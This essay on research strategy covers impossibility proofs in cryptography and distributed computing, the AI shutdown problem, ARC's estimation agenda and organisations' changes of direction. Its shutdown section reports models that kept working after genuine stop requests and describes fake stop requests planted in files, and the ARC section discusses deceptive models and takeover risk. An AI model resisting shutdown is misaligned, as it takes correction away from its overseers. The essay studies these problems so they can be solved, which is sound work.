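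Some alignment researchers reply that problems get solved through insufficient ideas. Copernicus's model of the solar system did not at first predict the planets' positions better than Ptolemy's. The mathematician Goro Shimura said his friend Yutaka Taniyama made many mistakes, but mostly in a good direction. The conjecture that came from their work later led to the proof of Fermat's last theorem. On this view, a field should encourage many different flawed ideas, because a flawless one will never come.

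A proposal's failure to solve the whole problem is a poor reason to reject it, since no scheme before 2009 solved computing on encrypted data either. But the famous examples of ideas that looked bad and succeeded are a selected sample, because most ideas that looked bad were bad and are now forgotten. Many mistaken ideas that succeeded also solved a different problem from the one intended, which is fine for science in general but not for people who need to solve alignment.

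The reply also doesn't help anyone choose between two flawed ideas. A researcher can reduce the risk of drifting towards easy work by writing down, before starting, which obstacle the partial result should remove and what would show that it hasn't. For debate training, the obstacle is supervising work that the judge cannot check. An experiment could test this with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge cannot work out, in a field where arguments are less clear-cut than in mathematics. If critics in that field mainly learned to mislead the judge, better scores on mathematics would be progress on an easier problem.

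## Changing the question after an impossibility proof

Someone who works on a partial result still hopes to solve the full problem later. An impossibility proof ends that hope, but it rarely ends the need behind the problem, so researchers look for a different problem that serves the same need. They have four main ways to find one:

- *Weaken the guarantee.* A checker for the halting problem may sometimes answer "don't know".
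- *Add an assumption about the world.* In robust control, the designer assumes that the model is wrong by no more than a stated amount.
- *Allow randomness or a small error.* Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme uses randomness to hide even a "yes" or a "no".
- *Restrict the class of cases.* A programmer can prove that insertion sort works without having a method that checks every sorting program.

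The impossibility proof is often the best guide to how to change the question. Each step uses some requirement or assumption. A researcher can look for a step that would fail if its requirement or assumption changed slightly, then ask whether the people who need a solution could accept that change.

### Programs that nobody can read

An *obfuscator* rewrites a program so that it produces the same outputs but nobody can understand how it works. If Alice found a fast way to factor large numbers, she could sell an obfuscated program that uses the method without revealing it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested another use in 1976. Encryption schemes at the time used the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. If the owner of a key published an obfuscated program that encrypted with it, anyone could send the owner secret messages, but only the owner could read them.

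The ideal obfuscator would turn every program into a *virtual black box*, which means people could feasibly work out nothing from the rewritten code that they couldn't also work out by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) proved that no such obfuscator exists.

The proof uses a program that reveals its own secret. The program contains two random 128-bit strings, α and β, and has two modes. In the first mode, it outputs β if the input is α, and a string of zeros otherwise. In the second mode, it takes the code of another program as input, runs that code on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

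Finding a useful input means guessing a 128-bit string, so someone who can only try inputs will almost certainly see only zeros and can't feasibly distinguish the program from a decoy whose first mode always outputs zeros. Someone who has the code can distinguish them in one run by feeding the first mode to the second, which outputs 1 for the real program and almost certainly 0 for the decoy. This works however scrambled the code is, because it requires only running the code, not reading it.

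Circuits accept inputs of only one length, so a circuit's scrambled code might be too long to use as an input. Barak and colleagues solved this with a program that lets its user run another circuit on an encrypted copy of α, one gate at a time. They also built programs whose entire source code anyone can reconstruct from any equivalent program. The impossibility holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or its output is occasionally wrong. It also affects Diffie and Hellman's idea, because in some secure encryption schemes, anyone who holds a program that encrypts with the key can recover the key.

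All these examples are contrived, so one response is to restrict the class of programs. Rothblum and Goldwasser mention positive results for very specific families. For example, a program that checks a password can store the password in scrambled form, then scramble the user's input and compare the two.

### A weaker guarantee for every program

Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker guarantees. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* only has to ensure that, if two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. The self-revealing program does not rule out this kind of obfuscator, because its secret is available from every program that computes the same function, so the obfuscator does not have to hide it.

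Goldwasser and Rothblum found that the new guarantee is the best possible in one sense, although it seemed weak because it doesn't name anything that the obfuscator must hide. Suppose some other method turns program P into a version P′ that reveals less. We can pad P with useless instructions until it is as long as P′, then apply the indistinguishability obfuscator to both. Nobody can tell the results apart, and the result from P′ cannot reveal more than P′ did, since anyone who had P′ could have produced it. The result from P therefore hides at least as much as P′ does.

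In 2013 Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and four colleagues published the first candidate for an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator for all circuits. In the same year, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters found a way to use one for Diffie and Hellman's purpose. Their scheme has two ingredients:

- a generator G, which stretches 128 random bits into 256 bits that look random
- a pseudorandom function F with a secret key

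The owner publishes an obfuscated program that takes a message and 128 random bits r. It outputs t = G(r) and the message masked with F(t). The owner, who has the key, can compute F(t) from t and remove the mask.

The proof that an eavesdropper cannot do the same starts by replacing t with 256 truly random bits, a change that nobody can feasibly notice. G has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs out of 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the published program would almost certainly never compute F at this t. The owner could then replace the key inside the program with a "punctured" key, which computes F everywhere except at t. This would not change any of the program's outputs, so nobody could tell which version the owner had obfuscated. A punctured key gives no usable information about F(t), so the mask hides the message.

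Sahai and Waters accepted a weaker guarantee and chose an encryption scheme that suited it, avoiding schemes that give away their key. Other researchers soon used indistinguishability obfuscation to build many more cryptographic tools.

The 2013 candidate relied on *multilinear maps*, a way of encoding secret numbers so that anyone can add them, multiply a limited number of them, and test whether the result is zero. Nobody had proved these maps secure under a well-studied hardness assumption. Over the next few years, cryptanalysts found that the zero tests leaked information about the secrets. They broke the main versions of the maps in many uses, along with several obfuscators built from them. Sahai was one of the attackers. Designers published repairs, and cryptanalysts broke some of these too.

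The attacks were strong evidence against particular constructions but little evidence against the definition. Meanwhile, theorists reduced how many secret numbers an obfuscator had to multiply together. Once they reached two, they could use *bilinear maps*, which cryptographers had trusted for years. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) completed this work with a construction whose security follows from four hardness assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. These assumptions are still unproved, and a large quantum computer would break the one about bilinear maps. The construction is also far too slow for practical use. But the weaker problem, which Barak and colleagues had posed nineteen years earlier and which might have had no solution, was now solvable under assumptions that most cryptographers accept.

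### Getting computers to agree

Changing the question led to practical results much sooner in distributed computing. Suppose several computers hold copies of a bank's records and must agree whether a payment went through. The University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* lists three requirements: every working machine decides in finite time, they all choose the same value, and one of them proposed that value.

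A network is *asynchronous* if messages can take any length of time to arrive. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1982; journal version 1985) proved that in such a network every deterministic consensus protocol may run forever, even if at most one machine can fail. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), this settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years.

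Suppose five machines each start with a 0 or a 1. If all start with 0 they must decide 0, and if all start with 1 they must decide 1. We can get from the first case to the second by changing one machine's starting value at a time. If each set of starting values allowed only one decision, then at some step changing a single machine's value would change the decision. But that machine might crash before sending anything. The other four would then behave identically before and after the change, so they could not reach different decisions. Some set of starting values must therefore allow either decision, depending on delays and crashes.

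Fischer and colleagues then showed that some order of deliveries keeps the machines undecided forever, even though every message eventually arrives. This happens because no machine can tell whether another has crashed or is just slow. If the others wait for a silent machine, they may wait forever, and if they go on without it, they may reach a decision that conflicts with its own.

The proof assumes that the machines behave deterministically, so one way to change the question is to let them act randomly. In 1983 Michael Ben-Or published a protocol in which the machines vote in rounds, and a machine flips a coin to choose its next vote if the votes it receives show no clear majority. If five machines all flip coins each round, the coins match one time in 16, and the chance that they never match in 100 rounds is about 0.2%. The machines never reach conflicting decisions, and the chance that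 they vote forever is zero.

Another option is to assume something about timing. In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer studied networks in which delays may be unlimited at first but stay within some bound from an unknown moment onwards. Leslie Lamport's protocol Paxos works well in such networks. A leader proposes a value, which becomes final once a majority of machines accept it. If the leader sends nothing for too long, another machine takes over and must first ask a majority what they have already accepted. Any two majorities share at least one machine, so the new leader will learn of any value that may already be final. Mistaking a slow leader for a crashed one causes a delay but cannot lead to conflicting decisions. Paxos can still stall if the network is unreliable enough, as the theorem implies, but many large databases rely on it or on similar protocols.

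### Agents that accept being switched off

People who run AI agents need to be able to stop them. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of 150 coding tasks and sessions, and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the source of the tasks, and none complied every time. Some kept working even after confirming that the request's digital signature was genuine.

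These failures were mostly harmless, but a more capable agent might disable its off switch. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. Its theorems describe agents by their preferences, here meaning roughly what an agent reliably chooses.

The first theorem has six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and that it cares about the consequences of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Under these conditions, the agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers the other outcome.

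The second theorem shows why a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Imagine an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts and then shuts down, either early or late. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer whenever the shutdown time is the same. Suppose it also satisfies *Completeness*, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent between 3 facts with an early shutdown and 3 with a late one, then it prefers 4 with an early shutdown to 3 with a late one. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. In at least 30 pairs, then, it has a preference, which gives it a reason to influence the button. A third theorem shows that an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes give up something now to influence the button later.

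An agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so Thornley uses the theorems as a guide to designing one. He chose to have it violate Completeness, as people often do. Someone who can't decide between two careers, for example, usually still can't decide after one employer offers an extra pound a month. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes that last equally long. Under further conditions that he expects competent agents to satisfy, such an agent is *neutral*, meaning it never gives up anything to change how long it is likely to run.

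Suppose an agent that allows shutdown discovers 5 facts if it stops early and 9 if it stops late, with a 90% chance of stopping early. If it resists, it discovers one fact fewer in either case, but the chance of stopping early falls to 10%. An agent that maximises the expected number of facts will resist, because resisting raises that number from 5.4 to 7.6. A neutral agent compares 5 with 4 for an early stop and 9 with 8 for a late one, so it allows the shutdown.

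Thornley acknowledges exceptions. An agent might build a factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the most convenient site, or create other agents that are not neutral. He expects people to notice such behaviour easily, since a neutral agent would not give up anything to conceal it.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the theorems show shutdown to be difficult in the cases that matter most. A dog that would rather eat something it found in the street may still drop it when told to. Likewise, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would then want to comply. This is a good objection to treating the theorems as an impossibility result for all useful agents. But it relies on the agent having roughly the right values, and Thornley wants a safeguard that still works if training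 has given the agent the wrong ones.

### Testing the proposal

Thornley and his co-authors train such agents by having them repeat the same task many times and reducing the reward for lengths they choose repeatedly. The reward is the share the agent collects of the coins available for its chosen length, multiplied by λ raised to the power n − (i − 1)/k. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the round, k is the number of possible lengths, and n is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. If λ = 0.9 and an agent with two possible lengths chose the short one in the first two rounds, its reward in the third is multiplied by 0.9 for another short run and by 1.11 for a long one. The agent does best by varying the length and collecting as many coins as it can each time.

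Thornley, Roman and colleagues first got this to work with simple agents moving around small grids (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, 2024). Cullen, Garland and colleagues then trained neural networks (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026). On new grids, these networks collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than conventionally trained networks, depending on the training algorithm.

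A fuller account on the forum LessWrong, *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes tests on two small language models. Training used choices between outcomes of known length. The hardest test used 500 new questions in which the model could pay a cost to make a late shutdown more likely, as in the example with the facts:

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Questions on which this was the likeliest choice, before and after |
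|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

The improvement is real, because the models had not trained on questions of this kind. But a neutral agent would never accept a worse result to influence shutdown, and a model that does so 30% of the time is not yet a reliable safeguard. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved the result at every length, so it may have learned to avoid such options in general rather than to be neutral. Both models only chose among labelled options in a written question, so the test is little evidence about an agent that can act on its own off switch.

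### When the new problem drops the need

Changing the question fails when the new problem is solvable only because it leaves out what people needed. For example, an agent that switches itself off as soon as it starts will never resist shutdown, but it does no useful work.

Before changing the question, researchers can write down something that a particular person wants to do with a solution. They should then work through that task using only what the new problem guarantees, and check that its assumptions hold where the person would rely on them. They should also look for something useless that would count as a solution to the new problem. If they find one, the problem is missing a requirement.

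Indistinguishability obfuscation passes the check for Diffie and Hellman's purpose, apart from the computation it requires. It will hide Alice's factoring method as well as any obfuscated program of similar size could, but this does not guarantee that the method stays hidden. An obfuscator with unlimited time can also meet the definition in a useless way, by going through all circuits in order of size and outputting the first one equivalent to the original, which might be readable. In 2001 the definition would have failed the check even for Diffie and Hellman's purpose, because nobody knew how to use it until 2013. A failed check is therefore a reason to look for missing requirements or new techniques before giving up on the new problem.

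The agreement protocols do better. Ben-Or's protocol decides with probability 1, and Paxos decides once the network behaves well for long enough. Both weaken the requirement to decide instead of dropping it, since without it, machines that never decided anything would count as a solution. The bank may have to wait, but its machines will not record conflicting decisions. Its engineers can measure message delays to see whether Paxos's timing assumption is reasonable. An aircraft whose computers must agree within ten milliseconds needs a stronger assumption, because neither protocol guarantees an answer by a fixed deadline.

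The main doubt about Thornley's proposal is whether the agent would do useful work. In one test grid, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect one worth 4. An agent that does each half the time gets a perfect usefulness score, because it always collects the best coin available for the run length it chose. But it averages 3 when it could get 4 every time. Thorstad points out that this loss can grow without limit. If the second coin were worth 400, the agent would average 201 and still get a perfect score. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They chose it because an agent that maximised its total would have to prefer running for longer, which is the preference they want to remove.

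How much this matters depends on who should decide how long an agent runs. If people decide, the agent has little need to extend its own run. But neutrality can also lead to bad decisions when the agent has no influence over its shutdown. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can earn its user $1 today, or $3 tomorrow if it is still running. A neutral agent that values a dollar equally on both days waits for the $3, which is sensible if the chance of shutdown before then is 1%. Because it ignores that chance, it would also wait if the chance were 99%, even though waiting would then earn only 3 cents on average. Developers can train an agent to give later rewards less weight, but that weight would not adjust to the risk in each new situation.

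The requirement to shut down on request is also incomplete unless it specifies whose requests count. Biyani and colleagues planted fake stop requests in files that models read while working, and gave the models no way to check signatures. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Fable 5 stopped in one, but under the same conditions it failed to comply with 23% of genuine requests on one set of tasks. Any attacker could halt an agent that obeys everyone, so a useful version of the problem has to include a way to verify who is asking.

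Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense. He and his co-authors plan to test this by training neutral agents and measuring everything they achieve, whatever length they choose. If the total is much lower than for ordinary agents, the proposal will have made shutdown easier by giving up much of the work people wanted the agents to do.

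## Deciding when to switch approach or stop

Whenever a problem stays unsolved, researchers have to choose between repairing their current proposal, trying a different one and giving up. Thornley will face this choice if neutral agents turn out to be much less useful than ordinary ones.

### A simple stopping rule

Suppose that a solution is worth V, that work costs c a year, and that a solvable problem yields a solution at a rate of L per year. If p is the chance that the problem is solvable, a year's work earns about pLV on average. It is worth its cost as long as

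p > c/(LV).

With V = 100, c = 2 and L = 0.2, the threshold is 2/20, or 0.1. A researcher who starts at p = 0.5 has even odds, and each year of failure multiplies them by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. After ln 9/0.2 ≈ 11 years, the odds are 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1, and the researcher should stop.

The rule does not include the money and years already spent, but c has to include the value of what the same people could have achieved on other work. Useful partial results reduce c. If they are worth 1 a year, c falls to 1, the threshold is 0.05, and the researcher can continue for about 15 years.

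A refutation can also be valuable. If it is worth R, and arrives at a rate of M per year when the problem is unsolvable, the researcher should continue while pLV + (1 − p)MR > c, or

p > (c − MR)/(LV − MR).

With R = 10 and M = 0.1, the threshold is 1/19, or about 0.05. The odds now fall more slowly, by a factor of e^(−0.1) a year, because the researcher has also failed to find a refutation, and they reach the threshold after about 29 years. Most of the extra time comes from this slower fall, since even the old threshold of 0.1 would now take 22 years to reach. If MR were 2 or more, the search for a refutation would be worthwhile on its own, and the researcher should continue until finding one answer or the other.

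The rule also assumes that the researcher knows L. Suppose instead that a solvable problem is equally likely to have a rate of 0.4 or 0.04, and that there is no prospect of a refutation. The researcher should then stop after just under seven years, even though there is still a 29% chance that a solution exists. By then, a solvable problem probably has the lower rate, and continuing the search is worth less on average than the effort it takes.

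### When the approach may be at fault

A researcher can also respond to failure by trying another approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies a researcher who can think of a new approach at any time, at a fixed cost. Each approach is valid with the same probability, independently of the others, and only a valid approach can succeed. The problem is either easy or hard, and valid approaches take longer to succeed on a hard problem. The researcher cannot observe which approaches are valid or how hard the problem is.

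If the researcher knew the difficulty, the best plan would be to work on each approach for the same fixed time and then drop it for good. When the difficulty is unknown, returning to old approaches is better.

In Wu's numerical example, an approach is valid with probability 75%, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 2 per unit of time on an easy problem and 1 on a hard one. A new approach costs a tenth of the prize, and a prize that arrives one unit of time later is worth 37% as much. The researcher should work on the first approach until time 1.06, on a second until 2.12, and then on both equally until 2.25. Only then should the researcher think of a third. Applying Bayes' rule to these figures gives:

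| Time without success | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance that the first approach is valid | Success rate of the first approach | Success rate of a new approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 1.06 | 60% | 41% | 0.52 | 1.05 |
| 2.12 | 69% | 43% | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 2.25 | 69% | 42% | 0.49 | 0.98 |

Between times 1.06 and 2.12, nobody works on the first approach, yet the chance that it is valid rises from 41% to 43%. It rises because the second approach has failed too, which makes the problem more likely to be hard and the first failure weaker evidence against the first approach. A new approach has not been tried, so the greater chance that the problem is hard only lowers its prospects. In this example, a new approach is worth the effort only when work on the old ones is about half as productive. At time 2.12 the old ones are slightly more productive than that,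 so the researcher goes back to them.

The researcher should also spend longer on each approach as failures accumulate. But as long as a hard problem can still be solved, there is no limit to how many approaches are worth trying. A valid approach would eventually succeed even on a hard problem, so one that has failed for long enough is almost certainly flawed. Flawed approaches fail on easy and hard problems alike, so the researcher's estimated probability that the problem is hard moves back towards 50%. At 50% it was worth thinking of the first approach, so it becomes worth thinking of another.

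This changes if "hard" means impossible. Every approach to an impossible problem fails, even a valid one, so each thorough failure is lasting evidence of impossibility. With the same 75% and even starting odds, the chance that the problem is solvable falls to 20% after one approach has failed completely, 6% after two and 1.5% after three. The value of a new approach also falls, eventually below the cost of thinking of one. Wu proves that there is then a maximum number of approaches worth trying. The researcher in his model keeps working on the old ones after reaching that maximum, but only because work itself has no cost. If each year of work had a cost, the stopping rule would end the project.

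A researcher who fears a problem is impossible should plan for a limited number of approaches, while one who thinks it is just hard can keep looking for new ones. In the model, approaches are independent, but real ones often share an assumption. Ten variants of the laser method for matrix multiplication, for example, were closer to one approach than to ten.

### The Alignment Research Center carries on

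The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has changed its approach several times while working on the same problem. It no longer pursues most of the methods in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. It turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, which is meant to detect when a network produces a good result for an unusual reason, such as a tampered camera. By June 2026 that work was mostly on hold too. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer writes that he can't explain how mechanistic anomaly detection would work, and suspects that none of his colleagues can either.

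In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted the more concrete goal of predicting a network's behaviour from its weights more accurately than is possible by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computing. The Center's *Competing with sampling* explains that random sampling is an extremely slow way to measure how often an AI causes a catastrophe if catastrophes are rare. With a good enough estimate of that rate, developers could train the AI to make catastrophes less likely without first seeing one.

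The Center calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it is made without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Winer's example is the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. If 530 of 1,000 checked numbers do, a sampler would estimate 53%. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the share is half and that the numbers are unrelated, so checking one number doesn't change its estimate for the others. Its overall estimate rises to about three millionths of a percentage point above 50%. If the true share were far from half, there should be a reason, which someone would need to supply to the estimator. The Center's agenda depends on such reasons always existing.

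The best result so far concerns networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, about the paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), describes a method that approximates the distribution of the numbers in each layer from that of the layer before. For networks with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, it needs about 1/n as much computing as sampling for the same accuracy. The post reports that, in tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. It also estimated the probability of some rare events to within 30%, when sampling with similar computing would have had only about a 1% chance of seeing one.

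This result is for random networks, which nobody needs to align. The Center compares it to the base case of a proof by induction, where the inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights. Training makes particular patterns in the network important, and the current method doesn't track them. The Center hopes to give the estimator "advice" about these patterns, but doesn't know what form the advice should take. Winer writes that his colleagues don't fully understand a single non-trivial case of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The Center has also published a collection of small trained networks as test cases. According to *algzoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1 500 parameters*, the largest one the Center's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

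The result of the obstacle test is therefore mixed. This approach has to start with estimating random networks, but better estimates of them may not help with trained ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for improving the estimates on random networks, so much of the resulting progress may be on the easier part.

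If indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, as most cryptographers believe, someone could scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the finished network would reveal how it works. Training might conceivably produce something similar. The Center responds by watching the training and recording each new structure as it forms. Adding this information changes the question, which is a sensible response to a worst-case obstacle. But the Center's tools must run from the start of training, so a company that only retrains an old network could not use them.

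### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's odds

David Matolcsi worked at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. He put the chance that the full plan would work at about zero, and published his reasons. His greatest worry was how to decide which facts need an explanation. A language model that follows "Barack" with "Obama" has learned a fact about the world, and nothing inside the network explains why that fact is true. But if the method could also accept "this model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it would miss a model that behaves well only to deceive people.

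Matolcsi also doubted that the search for explanations would use its computation on the right things. A model might contain the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them. A search that rewards good explanations could use up its computation rediscovering gravity and never find the deception. Explanations that refer to goals are another problem, because "The guard wants the camera to show a diamond, and it is competent" explains the picture equally well whether the guard protects the diamond or tampers with the camera.

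Paul Christiano, who returned to the Center as executive director in 2026, replied that the plan had changed. The Center now tries to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and takes only facts about the data as given, preferring simple ones. Good behaviour by a whole model would be far too complicated to count as a simple fact. This change answers much of the objection about where to draw the line, but makes the goal more ambitious. It also makes failure easier to recognise, because if the Center can't explain a model's behaviour on a purely computational task, it can't dismiss that behaviour as a brute fact.

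Christiano gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make human researchers obsolete. He thinks good explanations of what networks do very probably exist, but that finding one is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. He regards the work as a backup in case existing alignment methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he puts the chance of such a failure at 20–30%. He estimates that the Center's work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

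A 10% chance can justify a project if the prize is large enough, but the same reasoning can justify continuing long after the chance has become tiny. If V were 100,000 in the first example, the threshold would be 0.0001, and the researcher would carry on for 46 years. Matolcsi saw this danger and remarked that with such high stakes, any noticeable probability would have obliged him to stay. To avoid this, c should include the value of what the same people could do for the same goal elsewhere. If another project had a 1% chance each year of winning the same prize, c would be 0.01V and the threshold would be 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, however large V was. Christiano's case therefore depends less on the size of the stakes than on his judgment that few other projects offer as much. Someone who agreed with his 10% estimate but knew of a better project should still leave.

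He also expects that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. This is a strong reason to continue for now, because a year of work is a good test of the plan. Suppose there is a 60% chance of discovering within the year that a doomed plan will fail, and a sound plan never looks doomed. If the year passes without such a discovery, the chance of success rises from 10% to 22%.

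The test is only useful if the Center recognises a negative result. Christiano had expected to know by the end of 2022 whether his earlier theoretical work was promising, but the year ended without a clear answer. A better criterion comes from Matolcsi, who said he would be extremely impressed by one method that explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. If the Center still has no such method after the 12 months, its odds should fall well below 10%.

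The time available may be short in any case. In a November 2026 interview (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current path, and thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping it under control. He was still head of the Center at the time, and had joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit in September (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026).

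### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turns to policy

In 2020, leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024, the Institute announced that it would now put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed before somebody built superhuman AI. They had also found politicians and the public much more willing to listen in 2023 than they had expected.

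Under the stopping rule, L was too small for the time available, and c had risen because the Institute's staff had a better use for their time. Neither reason implies a low p. In 2022 Yudkowsky had written that nothing about the problem was impossible in principle, and that people with a textbook from a century in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence within six months. The Institute's decision is therefore evidence that a group with long experience of the problem did not expect to solve it in time. It is poor evidence that alignment has no solution, although people sometimes cite it that way.

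The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's team working on the mathematical foundations of agency left in 2024, and some members planned to continue the work elsewhere. The Institute set up a new team to study how governments could verify an agreement to halt AI development. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Institute's president, Nate Soares, published a book calling for such a halt. A long enough halt would also make technical research more promising again, so the new work serves the same need in a different way. Whether the switch was a good decision depends on whether governments act, and results in alignment theory can't show whether they will.

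### Google DeepMind lowers a priority

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, made a narrower decision in March 2025. The team had put much of its effort into *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates the internal activity of the network being studied as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each item would stand for one recognisable concept.

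Bushnaq had already warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that replacing part of a language model's activity with a sparse autoencoder's version usually made the model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, replied that nobody knew how to measure the quality of these tools, but guessed that they could still be useful. Both could be right, since a poor copy of a network may still help somebody find a particular concept in it.

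The team then tried the tools on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a language model. A much simpler method, which draws a single dividing line through the model's internal activity, did better. The team published this negative result and made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still considered them useful for exploring a network when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists both this announcement and a later essay by Nanda and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. By the time of that essay, the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress directly.

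The team made this decision well because it compared its favourite tool, sparse autoencoders, with an alternative that needed few resources, on a task that mattered. The result was evidence against the tool but not against interpretability as a whole. If the team had only compared sparse autoencoders with older ones, it could have reported steady improvement for years.

Some researchers have since returned to studying individual neurons, an approach the field had dropped before it adopted sparse autoencoders. The field dropped it partly because some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and other researchers misread this evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that model were easy to interpret. With later improvements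 to the architecture, and the same size and training data, he finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the practical evidence is more modest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the kind of simple method that also beat sparse autoencoders. Using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons helped auditors find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. So neurons are more useful than the field had assumed, though usually not the best option for detection.

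The return to neurons resembles the point in Wu's example where the researcher goes back to the first approach. When sparse autoencoders also disappointed, it became more plausible that networks are simply hard to understand, and less plausible that neurons had been the wrong thing to study. The networks and the tools for studying them had also improved, and this new evidence was a reason to look again even without Wu's model.

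### Stopping too late and stopping too early

These calculations arguably miss the main difficulty, which is that researchers don't stop when they should. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer gave randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although no one could get their money back. A researcher who has spent ten years on a problem has more to lose than the price of a ticket, including a reputation and colleagues who also believe the problem can be solved.

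If sceptics leave a project, the average estimate of its chances among those who remain goes up even though nobody has learned anything. Matolcsi reported that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance. He thought they would do something else if they were as pessimistic as he was. Someone judging a project should therefore ask former members as well as current ones, while remembering that former members have their own decision to justify.

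The opposite error is to stop just before a new method arrives. Even a researcher who follows the first stopping rule perfectly will sometimes do this. Of 1,000 problems with the figures given there, 500 have solutions. Researchers solve 444 of them within 11 years and abandon the other 56. A later historian may think they lacked the courage to continue with those 56, but they also abandoned 500 problems that had no solution and could not tell which were which. On average, continuing with all 556 would not have been worthwhile.

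A later solution does not show that the person who stopped would have found it. Dana Moshkovitz spent about two years on the minimum spanning tree problem, and the main ideas behind the method that solved it in 2026 came from an AI model. Another two years of her work might have made no difference. The laser method is a harder case, because the rule that replaced it was simple enough that somebody could have found it decades earlier. The people who refined the laser method could have switched to looking for such a rule without giving up on matrix multiplication.

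A researcher loses less by stopping if it is easy to start again. Before stopping, they can write down which approaches failed, at which step, and what new fact or tool would make the problem worth another attempt. If p has just reached 0.1 in the first example when a new tool doubles L to 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.05 and the problem is worth almost two more years of work. Better AI systems are such a tool for much of mathematics. A mathematician who has given up on a conjecture can give the notes to each new model and pay only for a few hours of computing. This makes c so small that even a very unlikely solution is worth looking for.

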